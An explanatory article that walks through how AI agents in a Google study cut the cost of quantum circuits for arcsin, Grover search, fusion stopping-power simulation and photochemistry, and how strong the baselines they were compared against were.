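The final 11% came from the coefficient lookup. Each bit of A, B and C depends only on the interval number, so the circuit can compute it as an XOR of products of that number's bits, for example s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅. XORs need only Clifford gates. In the kickmix version, each product needs ANDs, which take four T gates each, although several coefficient bits can share a product.

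The wider gate set allows what Shirobokov and colleagues call an inner-product block, which computes several products together. The idea is easiest to see with a single product, ab. The block puts the coefficient qubit, c, into the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and then changes the phase of |1⟩ relative to |0⟩. It applies four gates:

- a T gate to c;
- a T gate to c ⊕ a ⊕ b;
- an inverse T gate to c ⊕ a;
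- an inverse T gate to c ⊕ b.

Each gate turns the relative phase by +45° or −45°, depending on a and b. If either input is 0, two turns are positive and two are negative, so they cancel. If both inputs are 1, all four turns go the same way and add up to 180°. A final Hadamard gate converts a relative phase of 0° into |0⟩ and one of 180° into |1⟩, so the qubit then holds ab.

For the two products in x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄, separate ANDs would take eight T gates. Six are enough if the gates act on XORs that mix inputs from both products. One arrangement that works applies an inverse T gate to c, and T gates to the XORs of c with each of these:

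- x₃
- x₄
- x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄
- x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄
- x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄

After a correction with Clifford gates, the turns add up to 180° when exactly one of the two products is 1, and to a multiple of 360° otherwise.

A block that computes r products takes 2r + 2 T gates, while separate ANDs would take 4r. The final circuit has 41 blocks of two to seven products each. Together they compute 256 products with 594 T gates instead of 1,024. A block can also introduce an unwanted sign that depends on the interval, which the circuit cancels with Clifford gates.

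The blocks also save T gates indirectly. Each one writes its result straight into the coefficient qubit without scratch space, so the circuit can postpone more bits of B and C until it has added A. This leaves more free qubits for that addition. Looking up the coefficients and adding A took 1,348 T gates before the change and 894 after. This saving of 454 T gates accounts for the entire drop from 4,152 to 3,698.

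The block isn't allowed in Kickmix because the coefficient qubit is in superposition halfway through. But the block as a whole only changes one bit string into another, possibly with a phase. Programmers who know about the block could add it to a simulator as a single instruction, as they already do with the AND. In Lean, the agents could use it without anyone extending the simulator first.

### How much would survive a better baseline?

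The comparison favors the 2018 routine in some respects. Its error is about 10⁻⁶, eight times what the new task allows. The next more precise version that Häner and colleagues tested uses 50-bit numbers and four rounds of Newton's method. By their formulas, its square root alone would need 400 qubits and about 190,000 Toffolis, making Q·T nearly three times Google's baseline. That version may be more precise than necessary, but meeting the new error limit would certainly have required some extra work.

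Google's total also leaves out the steps that choose between the routine's two parts and combine their results, and the registers that must stay in use throughout, so Shirobokov and colleagues call it a lower bound. They also tried the code for a rival method, quantum CORDIC, which builds up the angle through a series of shifts and additions, but its largest error on this task was 0.009.

"Lower bound" is too strong, though, because Häner and colleagues describe their square-root count as an upper bound. Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits in each round, so the early rounds don't need full 35-bit arithmetic. Their formula for the complete arcsin routine also gives 91,240 Toffolis, which is lower than Google's total of 110,144. With 245 qubits, that would reduce the gain to about 240-fold, but the two totals aren't fully comparable because the 2018 formula leaves some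 intermediate results uncleared.

The baseline also uses old building blocks. Its adder takes 2n − 1 Toffolis for n-bit numbers, while Gidney's adder, which uses measured ANDs, takes about n. Heavey (2025) had already used such ANDs in *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates* to reduce the T counts of many arithmetic routines. Heavey counts seven T gates per Toffoli, so those totals can't be compared directly with Google's, which count four, but they show that an up-to-date baseline would have been lower.

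The square root makes the largest difference. Shirobokov and colleagues themselves estimate that replacing the old one could cut the gain to roughly 100-fold. The replacement is a circuit for 1/√x that Khattar and colleagues published in October 2026, with 7,735 Toffolis and 260 qubits. With those figures and the old polynomial, Q·T is about 4.4 × 10⁷, or 120 times that of the new routine. This estimate is rough because it ignores the multiplication that turns 1/√z into √z. The new square root appeared less than a month before Google's paper, so the older figure was a reasonable choice for a published baseline, even if it exaggerates how far the agents surpassed what experts could have assembled by then.

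Häner and colleagues also point out in the 2018 study that some algorithms can avoid the square root by rescaling their inputs to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, though this lowers their chance of success. For that easier range, their polynomial reaches an error of 10⁻⁷ with 134 qubits and 15,568 Toffolis, including those that erase the intermediate results. Its Q·T is about 8.3 million, still 23 times that of the new circuit, which covers the whole range from −1 to 1.

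## What was improved in Grover's search, if its scaling cannot be beaten?

The agents had plenty of room to improve on the eight-year-old routine for arcsin, but much less for search. Lov Grover published a quantum search algorithm in 1996, and researchers have since proved that no quantum algorithm can scale better. The number of queries needed to find one marked item in an unsorted list of N items must grow in proportion to √N, so the agents could only lower the constant in front of √N.

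### Search as a rotation

A query asks a black box, the oracle, whether an item is marked. Grover's algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N addresses and then repeats two operations:

1. A query reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude.
2. A fixed operation reflects every amplitude about the average, so an amplitude a becomes twice the average minus a.

With four items, every amplitude starts at ½. The query changes the marked one to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. The reflection then takes the three unmarked amplitudes to 0 and the marked one to 1, so a measurement finds the marked item with certainty after one query.

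Longer lists need more iterations. The state always consists of a marked part and an unmarked part, so a single angle describes the search's progress. With k marked items among N, the angle starts at θ, where sin²θ = k/N, and each iteration adds 2θ. After j iterations, a measurement finds a marked item with probability sin²((2j + 1)θ), which reaches 1 when the angle reaches 90°. For one marked item among 2²⁰ (about a million), θ is about 1/1024 radian, and the search takes about 804 iterations. An ordinary computer would need about half a million lookups on average.

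The rotation continues past 90° if the iterations continue. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of running the same 804 iterations on a list with four marked items. Each iteration then turns the state twice as far, so it ends near 180°, and the chance of finding a marked item is less than one in a million. The standard method therefore requires knowing how many items are marked.

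### Why the square root stays

The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one on a list with no marked item and one on a list with a single marked item. The runs differ only in that each query in the second run reverses the sign of the amplitude at the marked item's address. In the run with no marked item, each query spreads a total probability of 1 over N addresses, so a typical address has an amplitude of about 1/√N. Reversing its sign moves the state by at most 2/√N. After T queries, the states of the two runs are therefore at most about 2T/√N apart.

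To identify the item reliably, the final states must be about √2 apart, which is the distance between two perfectly distinguishable quantum states. This gives T ≥ √(N/2), or at least about 724 queries for 2²⁰ items. Grover's algorithm uses 804, which is already close to this bound.

Asymptotic bounds can't exclude an algorithm that is, say, 10% faster, as *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) points out. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* narrowed the gap between the lower bound and Grover's algorithm to a few percent. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1999) closed it by showing that, for any fixed number of queries up to the 804, Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible chance of success. Measuring partway through doesn't help, because a quantum computer could postpone those measurements to the end.

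Zalka's result limits the chance of success after a fixed number of queries, but a program that can finish early may use fewer than 804 on average.

### From 804 queries to 658

The success probability rises slowly as the angle nears 90°. On the million-item list it reaches 84% after 596 iterations, and the last 208 add only 16 percentage points. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed stopping at 596, measuring, and starting again if the result is wrong. On average, this takes about 88% as many queries as running all 804 iterations.

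However, an ordinary measurement that doesn't find the item sends the state back to roughly 0°, wasting all the work. Fang and Heunen (2026), in *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification*, avoid this with a weak measurement, which is less likely to find the item but disturbs the state less when it fails. In their introductory example, the state has reached 60°. They tune the measurement to succeed half the time and otherwise leave the state at 45°, so the next attempt needs only 15° more rotation. The average total rotation is 75°, compared with 90° for the standard method.

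Their best version waits at 45°, where each iteration raises the chance of success fastest. On the million-item list it works like this:

1. About 402 iterations bring the state to 45°.
2. A very weak measurement finds the item with probability of about 1/256.
3. If it fails, the angle drops by exactly the amount that one iteration adds. The program runs one iteration and tries again.

This takes 256 attempts on average, for a total of 402 + 256 = 658. In Google's version, a single query performs both the weak measurement and the sign reversal. The program slightly changes the usual preparation of the qubit that receives the oracle's answer, then measures that qubit after the query.

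| Method | Average queries for one item in 2²⁰ | Share of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Grover search | 804 | 100% |
| Early stopping (Boyer and colleagues) | 707 | 87.9% |
| Weak measurement (Fang and Heunen) | 658 | 81.8% |

These figures are approximate because they use constants that are exact only for infinitely long lists. Boyer and colleagues' calculation for this list, with a whole number of iterations, gives 706.

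Weak measurement lowers the average number of queries but makes the running time less predictable, and about a fifth of runs take more than the standard 804 queries. Zalka's bound limits how many runs can have finished by any given point, and adding up those limits gives a minimum average of about 402 queries, half of 804. Fang and Heunen proved that 658 is the lowest possible average for loops that return to the same angle after each failure, but a different kind of program might do better.

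### Several queries at once

Google's task adds parallel queries, with up to m allowed in each round. The list contains k marked items. The agents had to write one set of programs to find any marked item and another to find all of them. Both m and k are powers of two from 1 to 1,024, which makes 121 settings for each set of programs.

The program is given k and must return a correct answer with probability 1, so it can't use fewer queries by allowing occasional errors. Because only the expected number of rounds counts, a program can shuffle the addresses without increasing that number, so no arrangement of the marked items is harder than another.

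Zalka had also shown that making m queries in parallel can reduce the number of rounds needed to find a single item by at most a factor of √m. Making four queries at a time cuts 804 rounds to 402 but doubles the total number of queries to 1,608. Splitting the list into four blocks and searching them separately is enough to achieve this. Shirobokov and colleagues combined this split with Fang and Heunen's loop to get a stronger baseline for k = 1, which needs 329 rounds in this example.

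Splitting works less well with several marked items. If four items land at random in four blocks, the chance that each block gets exactly one is 9%. Otherwise, at least one block is empty and another has two or more, and the state in a crowded block rotates faster and can overshoot. *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism* (Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, 2000) instead runs m independent searches of the whole list, stops them all early and restarts if every one misses. This method is the baseline for finding any marked item when both m and k are at least 2.

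*Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries* (Grover and Radhakrishnan, 2004) finds all the marked items by splitting the list into random blocks. The number of marked items in each block is unknown, so the program counts down from an upper limit. Suppose a block contains two marked items and the program allows for three. It searches first as if there were three, which finds one about 92% of the time, then as if there were two, and finally as if there were one. If the first search misses, the second and third are certain to succeed because their assumptions are correct. If the first search succeeds, one item remains, and the program will find it by the last search at the latest.

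| Task | Settings | Baseline | Gain in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any | m = 1 or k = 1 (21 settings) | Fang and Heunen, with Zalka's blocks if m > 1 | None |
| Find any | m and k both at least 2 (100) | Gingrich and colleagues | 1.15-fold to 1.22-fold |
| Find all | k = 1 (11) | Same as for finding any | None |
| Find all | m = 1, k at least 2 (10) | Early stopping, repeated for each item | At least 1.07-fold |
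| Find all | m and k both at least 2 (100) | Schedule based on Grover and Radhakrishnan | Up to 2.57-fold |

The agents thus improved Grover's search only for lists with several marked items. They found no improvement for the textbook problem of a single marked item, with or without parallel queries.

### Old parts in new combinations

Some of the gains come from what Shirobokov and colleagues call automatic recombinations, which use new classical control to connect published quantum subroutines without changing them.

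One of them is useful when the marked items roughly equal or outnumber the parallel queries. Each of the m registers runs its own weakly measured search of the whole list. When one finds an item, the program crosses that item off and restarts only that register, while the others keep their progress.

Another is useful when k is close to √m. With so few items and so many blocks, most blocks contain at most one item, so a first sweep finds nearly everything. Any item still missing probably shares a block with one already found, so the program searches again only the blocks where it found an item, dividing them among all m registers.

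Other programs change the quantum search itself. The new method for finding any item treats each group of m addresses as a single candidate and searches for a group that contains a marked item. A round of m queries reverses a group's sign once for each marked item in it, so only groups with an odd number of marked items have their sign reversed at the end of the round. In a long list, a fraction of about mk/N of the groups contain exactly one marked item, and very few contain more. The parallel problem then becomes an ordinary search in which that fraction of the candidates is marked, and Fang and Heunen's loop applies.

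This gives the 18% saving over standard search in every setting. With two marked items in 2²⁰ and two queries per round, the average number of rounds falls from about 379 to 329. The baseline's independent searches do worse because their chances of success combine only as ordinary probabilities.

### Searching through sets of candidates

The largest gains in finding all items come from a more elaborate version of this idea. The program prepares a superposition of every set of m different addresses. Suppose items A and B are marked and m is 2. One round of queries reverses the sign of {A, C}, which contains one marked item. It leaves the signs of {A, B}, which contains two marked items, and {C, D}, which contains none, unchanged.

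A query therefore can't distinguish the complete set {A, B} from the useless set {C, D}. The program also needs an operation that moves amplitude between sets, and it uses the Johnson graph for this. Each point of the graph is a set of m addresses, and a line connects two sets if replacing one address turns one into the other. For example, {C, D} is connected to {A, C}, which is connected to {A, B}.

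The full procedure has four stages:

1. Prepare an equal superposition of all the sets.
2. Alternate rounds of queries with a fixed operation on the Johnson graph. This operation is the counterpart of Grover's reflection about the average and doesn't depend on which items are marked. Together, the two steps move amplitude from sets with no marked items towards sets that contain all of them.
3. Use one more round of queries to record which addresses in the set are marked, and measure how many there are.
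4. If any items are missing, try again or find the rest with another search.

The program ignores items it has already found, so later attempts search only for the missing ones. The method works best when k is no larger than m, since otherwise no set could contain every marked item.

One pass over N items, with m queries per round, takes fewer than √(N/m) rounds. For 2²⁰ items and 16 queries per round, it looks for up to 16 marked items together in fewer than 256 rounds. Standard search would need 201 rounds to find the item if only one were marked. The method never divides the list, so it avoids the problem of crowded and empty blocks, and all m queries contribute to the same search.

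Shirobokov and colleagues report only the combined gain for each setting because the mechanisms interact, so it is unclear how much of the 2.57-fold gain would have remained if the agents had been limited to recombining published methods.

### How strong is the comparison?

The baseline for the 2.57-fold figure is partly Google's own work. Grover and Radhakrishnan wanted to know how the number of rounds grows, so they left the constants unspecified and required a success probability of only ¾. Shirobokov and colleagues had to turn this into a complete schedule that always succeeds. It makes two passes, each counting down as described above. They chose the best starting number for the first pass, and the second finds whatever remains.

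That reconstruction is reasonable, but nobody has shown it is the best. A third pass or a different way of handling crowded blocks might reduce the number of rounds. If a better schedule needed 30% fewer rounds in the setting with the largest gain, the 2.57-fold improvement would shrink to 1.8-fold.

The baseline for finding all marked items with one query at a time is also easy to improve. It repeats Boyer and colleagues' early-stopping search for each item, and replacing that search with Fang and Heunen's loop would give a 1.07-fold gain without any new quantum idea. Google made this kind of substitution for a single marked item but otherwise compared the agents' programs with methods from individual papers.

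The new circuits can also entangle registers that the older protocols kept separate. Sixteen independent searches could run on 16 quantum computers that exchange only ordinary messages. The search through sets needs all 16 addresses in one joint superposition, so the improvement requires a single large machine or quantum links between smaller ones. For 16 marked items in 2²⁰, the addresses, flags and list of found items alone take 656 qubits. Comparing the two methods by query rounds is still fair, because Zalka's lower bound and Grover and Radhakrishnan's both allow entangled registers.

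The proved constants also apply only to sufficiently long lists. With m and k both equal to 1,024, the formula for finding any item gives less than one round for a list of 2²⁰, which is impossible. And the program has to be given k, which users often won't know. Fang and Heunen have a version for an unknown number of marked items, but it takes about 1.28 times as many queries as standard search does when the number is known.

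## How did the fusion simulation become 11.8 times cheaper?

Unlike the search programs, the fusion program is for a specific application. It simulates how hot, dense hydrogen slows down an alpha particle, a helium nucleus with two protons and two neutrons.

In inertial-confinement fusion, a laser or another driver compresses a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The fusion of deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases an alpha particle with an energy of 3.5 million electronvolts. The alpha particles heat the fuel as they slow down. *Experimental discrimination of ion stopping models near the Bragg peak* explains that this heating must outweigh all energy losses for the fuel to ignite. Designers therefore need to know the fuel's stopping power, the energy a particle loses per unit of distance.

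Measuring stopping power is hard because the fuel spends much of its time as warm dense matter, in which electrons interact strongly and both heat and quantum effects are important. In *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design*, Rubin, Berry and colleagues (2023) explain that laboratories can make only short-lived, uneven samples of it, and must determine the sample's temperature and density as well as the particle's energy loss. Most measurements in plasmas are at high speeds, where the theories agree with the data. The Bragg-peak experiment took data at lower speeds, where stopping is strongest and the theories are least certain, and ruled out several standard models. In another experiment, described in Newswise's *New method for measuring high energy density plasmas*, the energy loss in warm dense matter disagreed sharply with models based on classical physics,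 and simulations based on quantum mechanics came closest.

Describing this system exactly could take up to 2³⁹⁴⁸ amplitudes, so physicists approximate it with mean-field methods, in which each electron responds to the average effect of all the others. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Google unleash new possibilities in quantum computing* reports that stopping-power calculations still take tens to hundreds of millions of processor hours a year on some of the largest supercomputers in the US nuclear-security programme. The averaging also introduces an error that is hard to estimate or reduce, particularly when a fast particle has driven the electrons far from equilibrium. Shirobokov and colleagues write that no method for ordinary computers is both efficient and systematically improvable.

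### One alpha particle and 500 runs

The simulation covers a cube of fuel about 0.7 nanometres wide, which repeats in every direction. It contains 216 fixed protons, one moving alpha particle and 218 electrons, which balance the protons' charge of 216 and the alpha particle's charge of 2. The model uses ordinary hydrogen, but deuterium and tritium would give the same result because only the charge of the fixed hydrogen nuclei matters.

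The alpha particle starts at about 3% of the speed of light. Its energy is then about 1.6 million electronvolts, less than half of what it had when it formed. A full calculation has four steps:

1. Prepare the electrons in a random sample of their hot state, and the alpha particle as a wave packet with a narrow range of speeds.
2. Simulate the motion for a time t.
3. Measure the alpha particle's kinetic energy.
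4. Repeat this 50 times for each of ten values of t, and fit a line through the ten average energies.

The slope of the line shows how quickly the alpha particle loses energy, and dividing that rate by the particle's speed gives the stopping power. The times range from 1 to 10 atomic units, or about 24 to 240 attoseconds (an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second). In the longest run, the alpha particle travels about three times the width of the cube.

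Simulations on ordinary computers usually hold the alpha particle's speed fixed. The force on the electrons then changes with time in a prescribed way, so the Hamiltonian changes too. Rubin and colleagues instead made the particle part of the quantum system and let it slow down. This adds few gates and keeps the Hamiltonian constant, which allows a simpler quantum algorithm.

### The baseline

Google's baseline is the algorithm that Rubin and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Rubin, Tanuj Khattar and Ryan Babbush also worked on the new study, so they are partly comparing the agents' work with their own.

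The published algorithm uses 5,650 logical qubits. Its one-norm λ, which determines the number of walk steps, is 1,744,784 hartree. The average run lasts 5.5 atomic units, so it takes about 9.6 million walk steps. At 24,980 Toffolis per step, this comes to 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates and a Q·T of 5.42 × 10¹⁵ per run.

Shirobokov and colleagues calculated these totals from the published parameters. The 2023 preprint lists 1.99 × 10¹⁷ Toffolis for all 500 runs, while the new calculation gives 1.20 × 10¹⁴, about 1,660 times fewer. The preprint's own formula has an extra factor of two, but with the same parameters it gives only about 2.4 × 10¹⁴, so the printed total looks like a mistake. Using the printed total as the baseline would have increased the gain from 11.8-fold to nearly 20,000-fold.

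The new calculation also changes which of the older methods is best. Rubin and colleagues had considered a second method, a product formula, which alternates between short bursts of motion under the kinetic energy and under the electrical forces. They estimated that it would need 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffolis on 6,170 qubits, which seemed more than a hundred times better than the preprint's total for walk steps. It is 11.7 times worse than the recalculated total, so Google didn't use it as the baseline.

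### Why the baseline needs so many steps

More than 90% of the baseline's λ comes from the forces between electrons and protons and between pairs of electrons. The baseline has 47,088 electron–proton pairs and 23,653 electron–electron pairs, and each pair adds 22.53 hartree to λ, for a total of about 1.59 million hartree.

Real electrons in this system would never have that much energy, but λ has to allow for every state that the qubits can hold. Each electron has its own register, and nothing in the hardware prevents all 218 registers from holding the same position. Because a walk step works with H/λ, λ must be at least as large as the most extreme energy in any of these states, including one with all 218 electrons on top of a single proton.

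Rubin and colleagues had identified a different bottleneck. Within each step, their circuit swaps the coordinates of the interacting particles into a fixed workspace and back, which by their formula takes about two thirds of the Toffolis. They thought the swapping was unlikely to improve much unless the algorithm represented the electrons differently. The agents changed the representation, and most of their savings came from reducing the number of steps.

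### From momentum to position

The baseline describes each electron by its momentum, so it represents an electrical interaction between two electrons as a transfer of momentum from one to the other. The circuit needs a weight for every possible transfer.

The new circuit applies a quantum Fourier transform to all the electrons in every walk step. This changes their description from momentum to position on a three-dimensional grid, where the interaction energy of two particles is a number that depends on the distance between them. The circuit applies the electrons' interactions with one another, with the protons and with the alpha particle, then transforms the electrons back to momentum form. It handles the kinetic energy and the force between the alpha particle and the protons in momentum form.

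This change reduces each pair's contribution to λ from 22.53 to 11.3 hartree, but the extra gates in each step cancel the saving. Switching between position and momentum isn't new either, since Rubin and colleagues' product formula already does it. But working on a grid lets the circuit treat close and distant pairs differently and check how many electrons are at a particular point.

Distinguishing close pairs from distant ones helps because the interaction rises steeply at short range. In the baseline, a few very close positions determine the weight for every pair. The new circuit splits the interaction at 1.4 hartree, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.6 Bohr radii, or 0.03 nanometres. The long-range part adds 0.74 hartree to λ for each pair, 30 times less than in the baseline. Across all 70,741 pairs, that totals about 52,000 hartree instead of 1.59 million.

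The short-range part still contains the large energies, but it is nonzero at only about a hundred grid points around each particle. The circuit uses Pauli exclusion in this part.

### Counting electrons with a cosine

The Pauli exclusion principle says that two electrons with the same spin cannot be at the same grid point. It follows from the symmetry rule that exchanging two such electrons must reverse the sign of the amplitude. If they are at the same point, exchanging them changes nothing, which means the amplitude must equal its own negative and is therefore 0. Electrons have two possible spin directions, so a grid point can hold at most two of them.

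Suppose a proton's short-range attraction gives an electron at a certain grid point an energy of −5 hartree. If n electrons are there, their total energy is −5n hartree. A circuit that simply adds up the contributions has to allow for n = 218, and so for an energy of −1,090 hartree, even though n can only be 0, 1 or 2 in nature.

The new circuit avoids this by writing −5n as −5 + 5(1 − n). The first −5 is the same for every state, so it has no effect on the motion. That leaves the factor 1 − n, which the circuit produces by interference:

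1. It splits the computation into two branches of equal weight.
2. It compares the position of every electron with the grid point.
3. For each electron at that point, it multiplies the amplitude by i in one branch and by −i in the other.
4. It recombines the branches, which averages their factors.

The average for n electrons is (iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ)/2, which equals cos(πn/2).

| Electrons at the point (n) | Factor needed (1 − n) | Factor produced (cos(πn/2)) |
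|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 218 | −217 | −1 |

For one electron, i and −i cancel, and for two, both branches have a factor of −1. The match is therefore exact for every number of electrons that can occur at one point. With three electrons, the circuit would produce an energy of −5 hartree instead of −15, but the agents proved in Lean that no physically allowed state has three electrons at one point.

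The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so this grid point adds only 5 hartree to λ. Previously, it would have added to λ once for every electron that could be there. However, using the cosine requires checking the positions of all the electrons, which takes many T gates. Beyond 0.6 Bohr radii, the interaction is too weak to justify those gates, so the circuit uses the cosine only at short range.

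Rubin and colleagues had already used a similar restriction when they estimated the error of the product formula. They assumed that the other electrons were packed around one electron as tightly as the grid allows, rather than all at the same point. The agents found a way to build such a restriction into the circuit, where it reduces the number of walk steps.

Altogether, λ falls almost 12.9-fold, to about 135,600 hartree. Some of this reduction must come from representing terms other than the electron–proton and electron–electron interactions more efficiently. Those other terms, such as the kinetic energy, add up to about 151,000 hartree in the baseline, so eliminating the interactions completely would have reduced λ only 11.6-fold.

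### Remembering the total momentum

The protons can be anywhere in the cube and usually lie between grid points. To apply a proton's attraction, the circuit shifts all 218 electrons by the same distance so that the proton lines up with a grid point, then shifts them back.

In momentum form, shifting an electron by a distance R changes only its phase, by an angle equal to its momentum times R (in suitable units). Shifting all the electrons therefore changes the phase by their total momentum times R. The circuit can add the 218 momenta and apply one phase for the sum, instead of working out a separate phase for each electron.

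Earlier versions of the new design calculated this sum before each of the two shifts and erased it afterwards, so they added up all the momenta four times per walk step. This accounted for about a fifth of the T gates. Most of this work was unnecessary because forces between electrons can't change their total momentum, since whatever one electron gains, another loses. Only the protons and the alpha particle can change it, and they act on the electrons while the circuit is in position form.

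The final circuit therefore keeps the total momentum in a register from one walk step to the next. It clears the register just before the part of the step that is in position form and calculates the new total just after. This takes two sums instead of four and reduces the T gates per step by 10%.

The register that stores the total momentum has 42 qubits. Each electron's momentum has three components between −31 and 31, so each component of the total lies between −6,758 and 6,758 and takes 14 bits, including the sign. The register accounts for about 1% of the circuit's qubits, so storing the total is worthwhile when the aim is to reduce Q·T.

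### Where the 11.8 comes from

The table compares an average run of the two circuits.

| | Baseline | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30 times fewer |
| Walk steps | 9.60 million | 747,000 | 12.8 times fewer |
| T gates per step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42 times more |
| T gates in total | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.07 times fewer |
| Q·T | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times lower |

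The rounded factors give 12.8 × 1.30 ÷ 1.42 = 11.7, and the unrounded ones give 11.8. Almost all of the improvement comes from taking fewer steps. A search aimed only at shortening the walk step would have rejected this circuit, because each step needs 42% more T gates than before.

Since 3,948 qubits store the particles, the agents could reduce only the number of ancillas, which they cut from 1,702 to 390. These include the 42 qubits for the total momentum, 48 in a special state that the circuit uses to apply precise phases, and 87 that control the walk step and hold its data. The remaining 213 are workspace that the subroutines use in turn. Several teams refined this arrangement together.

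### What the total leaves out

The total leaves out preparing the initial state and making the final measurement. Preparing the electrons' state takes work roughly proportional to the number of possible momentum states times the number of electrons, a product of about 55 million here. This is small compared with 10¹¹ T gates unless each unit of work takes hundreds of gates.

The accuracy of the starting state is a more serious limitation. Researchers believe that preparing an exact thermal state is exponentially hard in general, even for a quantum computer. Rubin and colleagues therefore draw the starting states from a mean-field calculation, which is related to the methods the quantum computer is supposed to improve on, but simpler. They cite evidence that this is often a very good approximation for warm dense matter at rest. Any error in the starting state can still carry over into the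 stopping power, however accurately the circuit simulates what happens next.

The 50 repetitions at each time are also an estimate, based on simulations on ordinary computers. Rubin and colleagues found that 10 to 1,000 could be needed, depending on the particle's speed and the accuracy required. This number doesn't change the 11.8-fold gain, but it affects how useful the new circuit would be. With 50 repetitions, a complete calculation takes about 5 × 10¹³ T gates and gives the stopping power for only one initial speed in one kind of fuel sample, while fusion designers need values for many speeds, temperatures and densities.

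Finally, the new circuit has to apply the Hamiltonian correctly only to states that obey the exclusion principle, while the baseline does so for every state that the registers can hold. Physicists lose nothing by this restriction, because real electrons always obey the principle.

Imperfect preparation could leave a small forbidden component in the starting state, and the circuit might simulate that component incorrectly. But the error would stay small, because quantum evolution acts on each part of a superposition separately and preserves its size. A forbidden component with amplitude 0.001 could add at most 0.002 to the error in the final state, compared with the 0.01 the specification allows.

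## How did the photochemistry simulation become eight times cheaper?

In the fusion simulation, the protons stay in place while the electrons and the alpha particle move. The photochemistry simulation lets every nucleus move and treats all of them quantum mechanically, because most of theoretical chemistry relies on an approximation that fails for light-driven reactions.

### Why the nuclei have to move

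Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so electrons usually adjust almost instantly when the nuclei move. The Born–Oppenheimer approximation uses this to split the problem in two, as *Quantum simulation of real-space dynamics* (2022) describes. Chemists first calculate the electrons' energy for many fixed arrangements of the nuclei, then use those energies to calculate how the nuclei move.

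This works as long as the electrons stay in one state, normally the lowest. When a molecule absorbs light, its electrons jump to a higher state, where different forces act on the nuclei. As the nuclei move, the energies of two electron states can come so close that the motion switches the electrons from one to the other. The molecule can then be in a superposition of both states, and no single set of forces describes how the nuclei move. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulations of Chemistry in First Quantization* (2021) notes that the approximation can also fail for light nuclei, such as hydrogen, which can tunnel through energy barriers.

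Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer*, explain that ordinary computers have many approximate methods for such reactions but no efficient one that works in general. The approximations can get important results wrong, such as how often a molecule ends up in each of its states, while exact methods need resources that grow exponentially with the number of particles. *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026) therefore names photochemistry as a likely early application of its quantum algorithm. *Quantum simulation of real-space dynamics* cites an earlier finding that, for reactions with more than four atoms, simulating all the particles together takes a quantum computer less work than using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, the usual shortcut.

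### One molecule for one femtosecond

The molecule is C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, a model of compounds that chemists have proposed for harvesting sunlight. Light makes an electron and two protons move within it. The molecule has 47 nuclei and 187 electrons. Each of these 234 particles has three position coordinates, and each coordinate takes 8 qubits, for a total of 5,616 qubits. The circuit has to reproduce one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of motion with an error of at most 0.01.

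One femtosecond is a very short time, since a hydrogen molecule takes about eight femtoseconds to vibrate once. It is a unit for comparing methods, and simulating 100 femtoseconds would take about 100 times as many T gates.

Pocrnic and colleagues, most of whom work at the quantum computing company Xanadu, published the first estimate for this molecule in February 2026. Their circuit needs 6,198 qubits and 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffolis, for a Q·T of 6.77 × 10¹⁵. In August, *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* (Pocrnic and Motlagh, 2026) showed that circuits of this kind need fewer walk steps than earlier proofs required.

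Their result concerns the polynomial that turns walk steps into evolution in time. Its terms become negligible soon after their number passes λt, but the earlier proof only guaranteed that it was safe to stop at about 1.36 λt, which gave an estimate of 12,136,779 steps for this molecule. The new proof shows that the same circuit can stop after 8,930,416 steps, only about 700 more than λt.

Shirobokov and colleagues applied Pocrnic and Motlagh's result to this molecule, which Pocrnic and Motlagh themselves had not done, to compare the agents' circuit with the strongest baseline available. This lowered the baseline's Q·T to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. Against the published figure, the gain would have been 11.2-fold instead of 8.22-fold. The new circuit also takes barely more than λt steps, so the larger figure would have credited the agents with a saving that Pocrnic and Motlagh had already found.

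### Copying instead of swapping

The 234 particles form 27,261 pairs, and every pair interacts. As in the fusion baseline, an index selects a pair, and the circuit swaps the coordinates of those two particles into a fixed workspace and back. The swaps account for 52% of the baseline's T gates per step.

The new circuit leaves the particles in place and copies the coordinates of the selected pair into ancillas. This is consistent with the rule that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, because a controlled-NOT copies a bit's value separately in each part of a superposition. The copy is entangled with the original, so it isn't a second, independent particle.

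The main advantage of copying the coordinates instead of swapping them is that copies take fewer gates to undo. Swapped coordinates exist in only one place, so the program has to move them back with as many gates as the swap took. A copy can be erased with a Hadamard gate and a measurement, like the result of an AND, because the original is still there to determine the correction. Copying takes 24,194 T gates, and erasing the copies takes only 908. One team passed this idea to another at a conference, and it produced the largest single cut.

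### Sampling 1/r

The energy of two charged particles is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The circuit can compute r² fairly easily by subtracting and squaring whole-number coordinates, but it then needs a square root and a division, which both take many gates.

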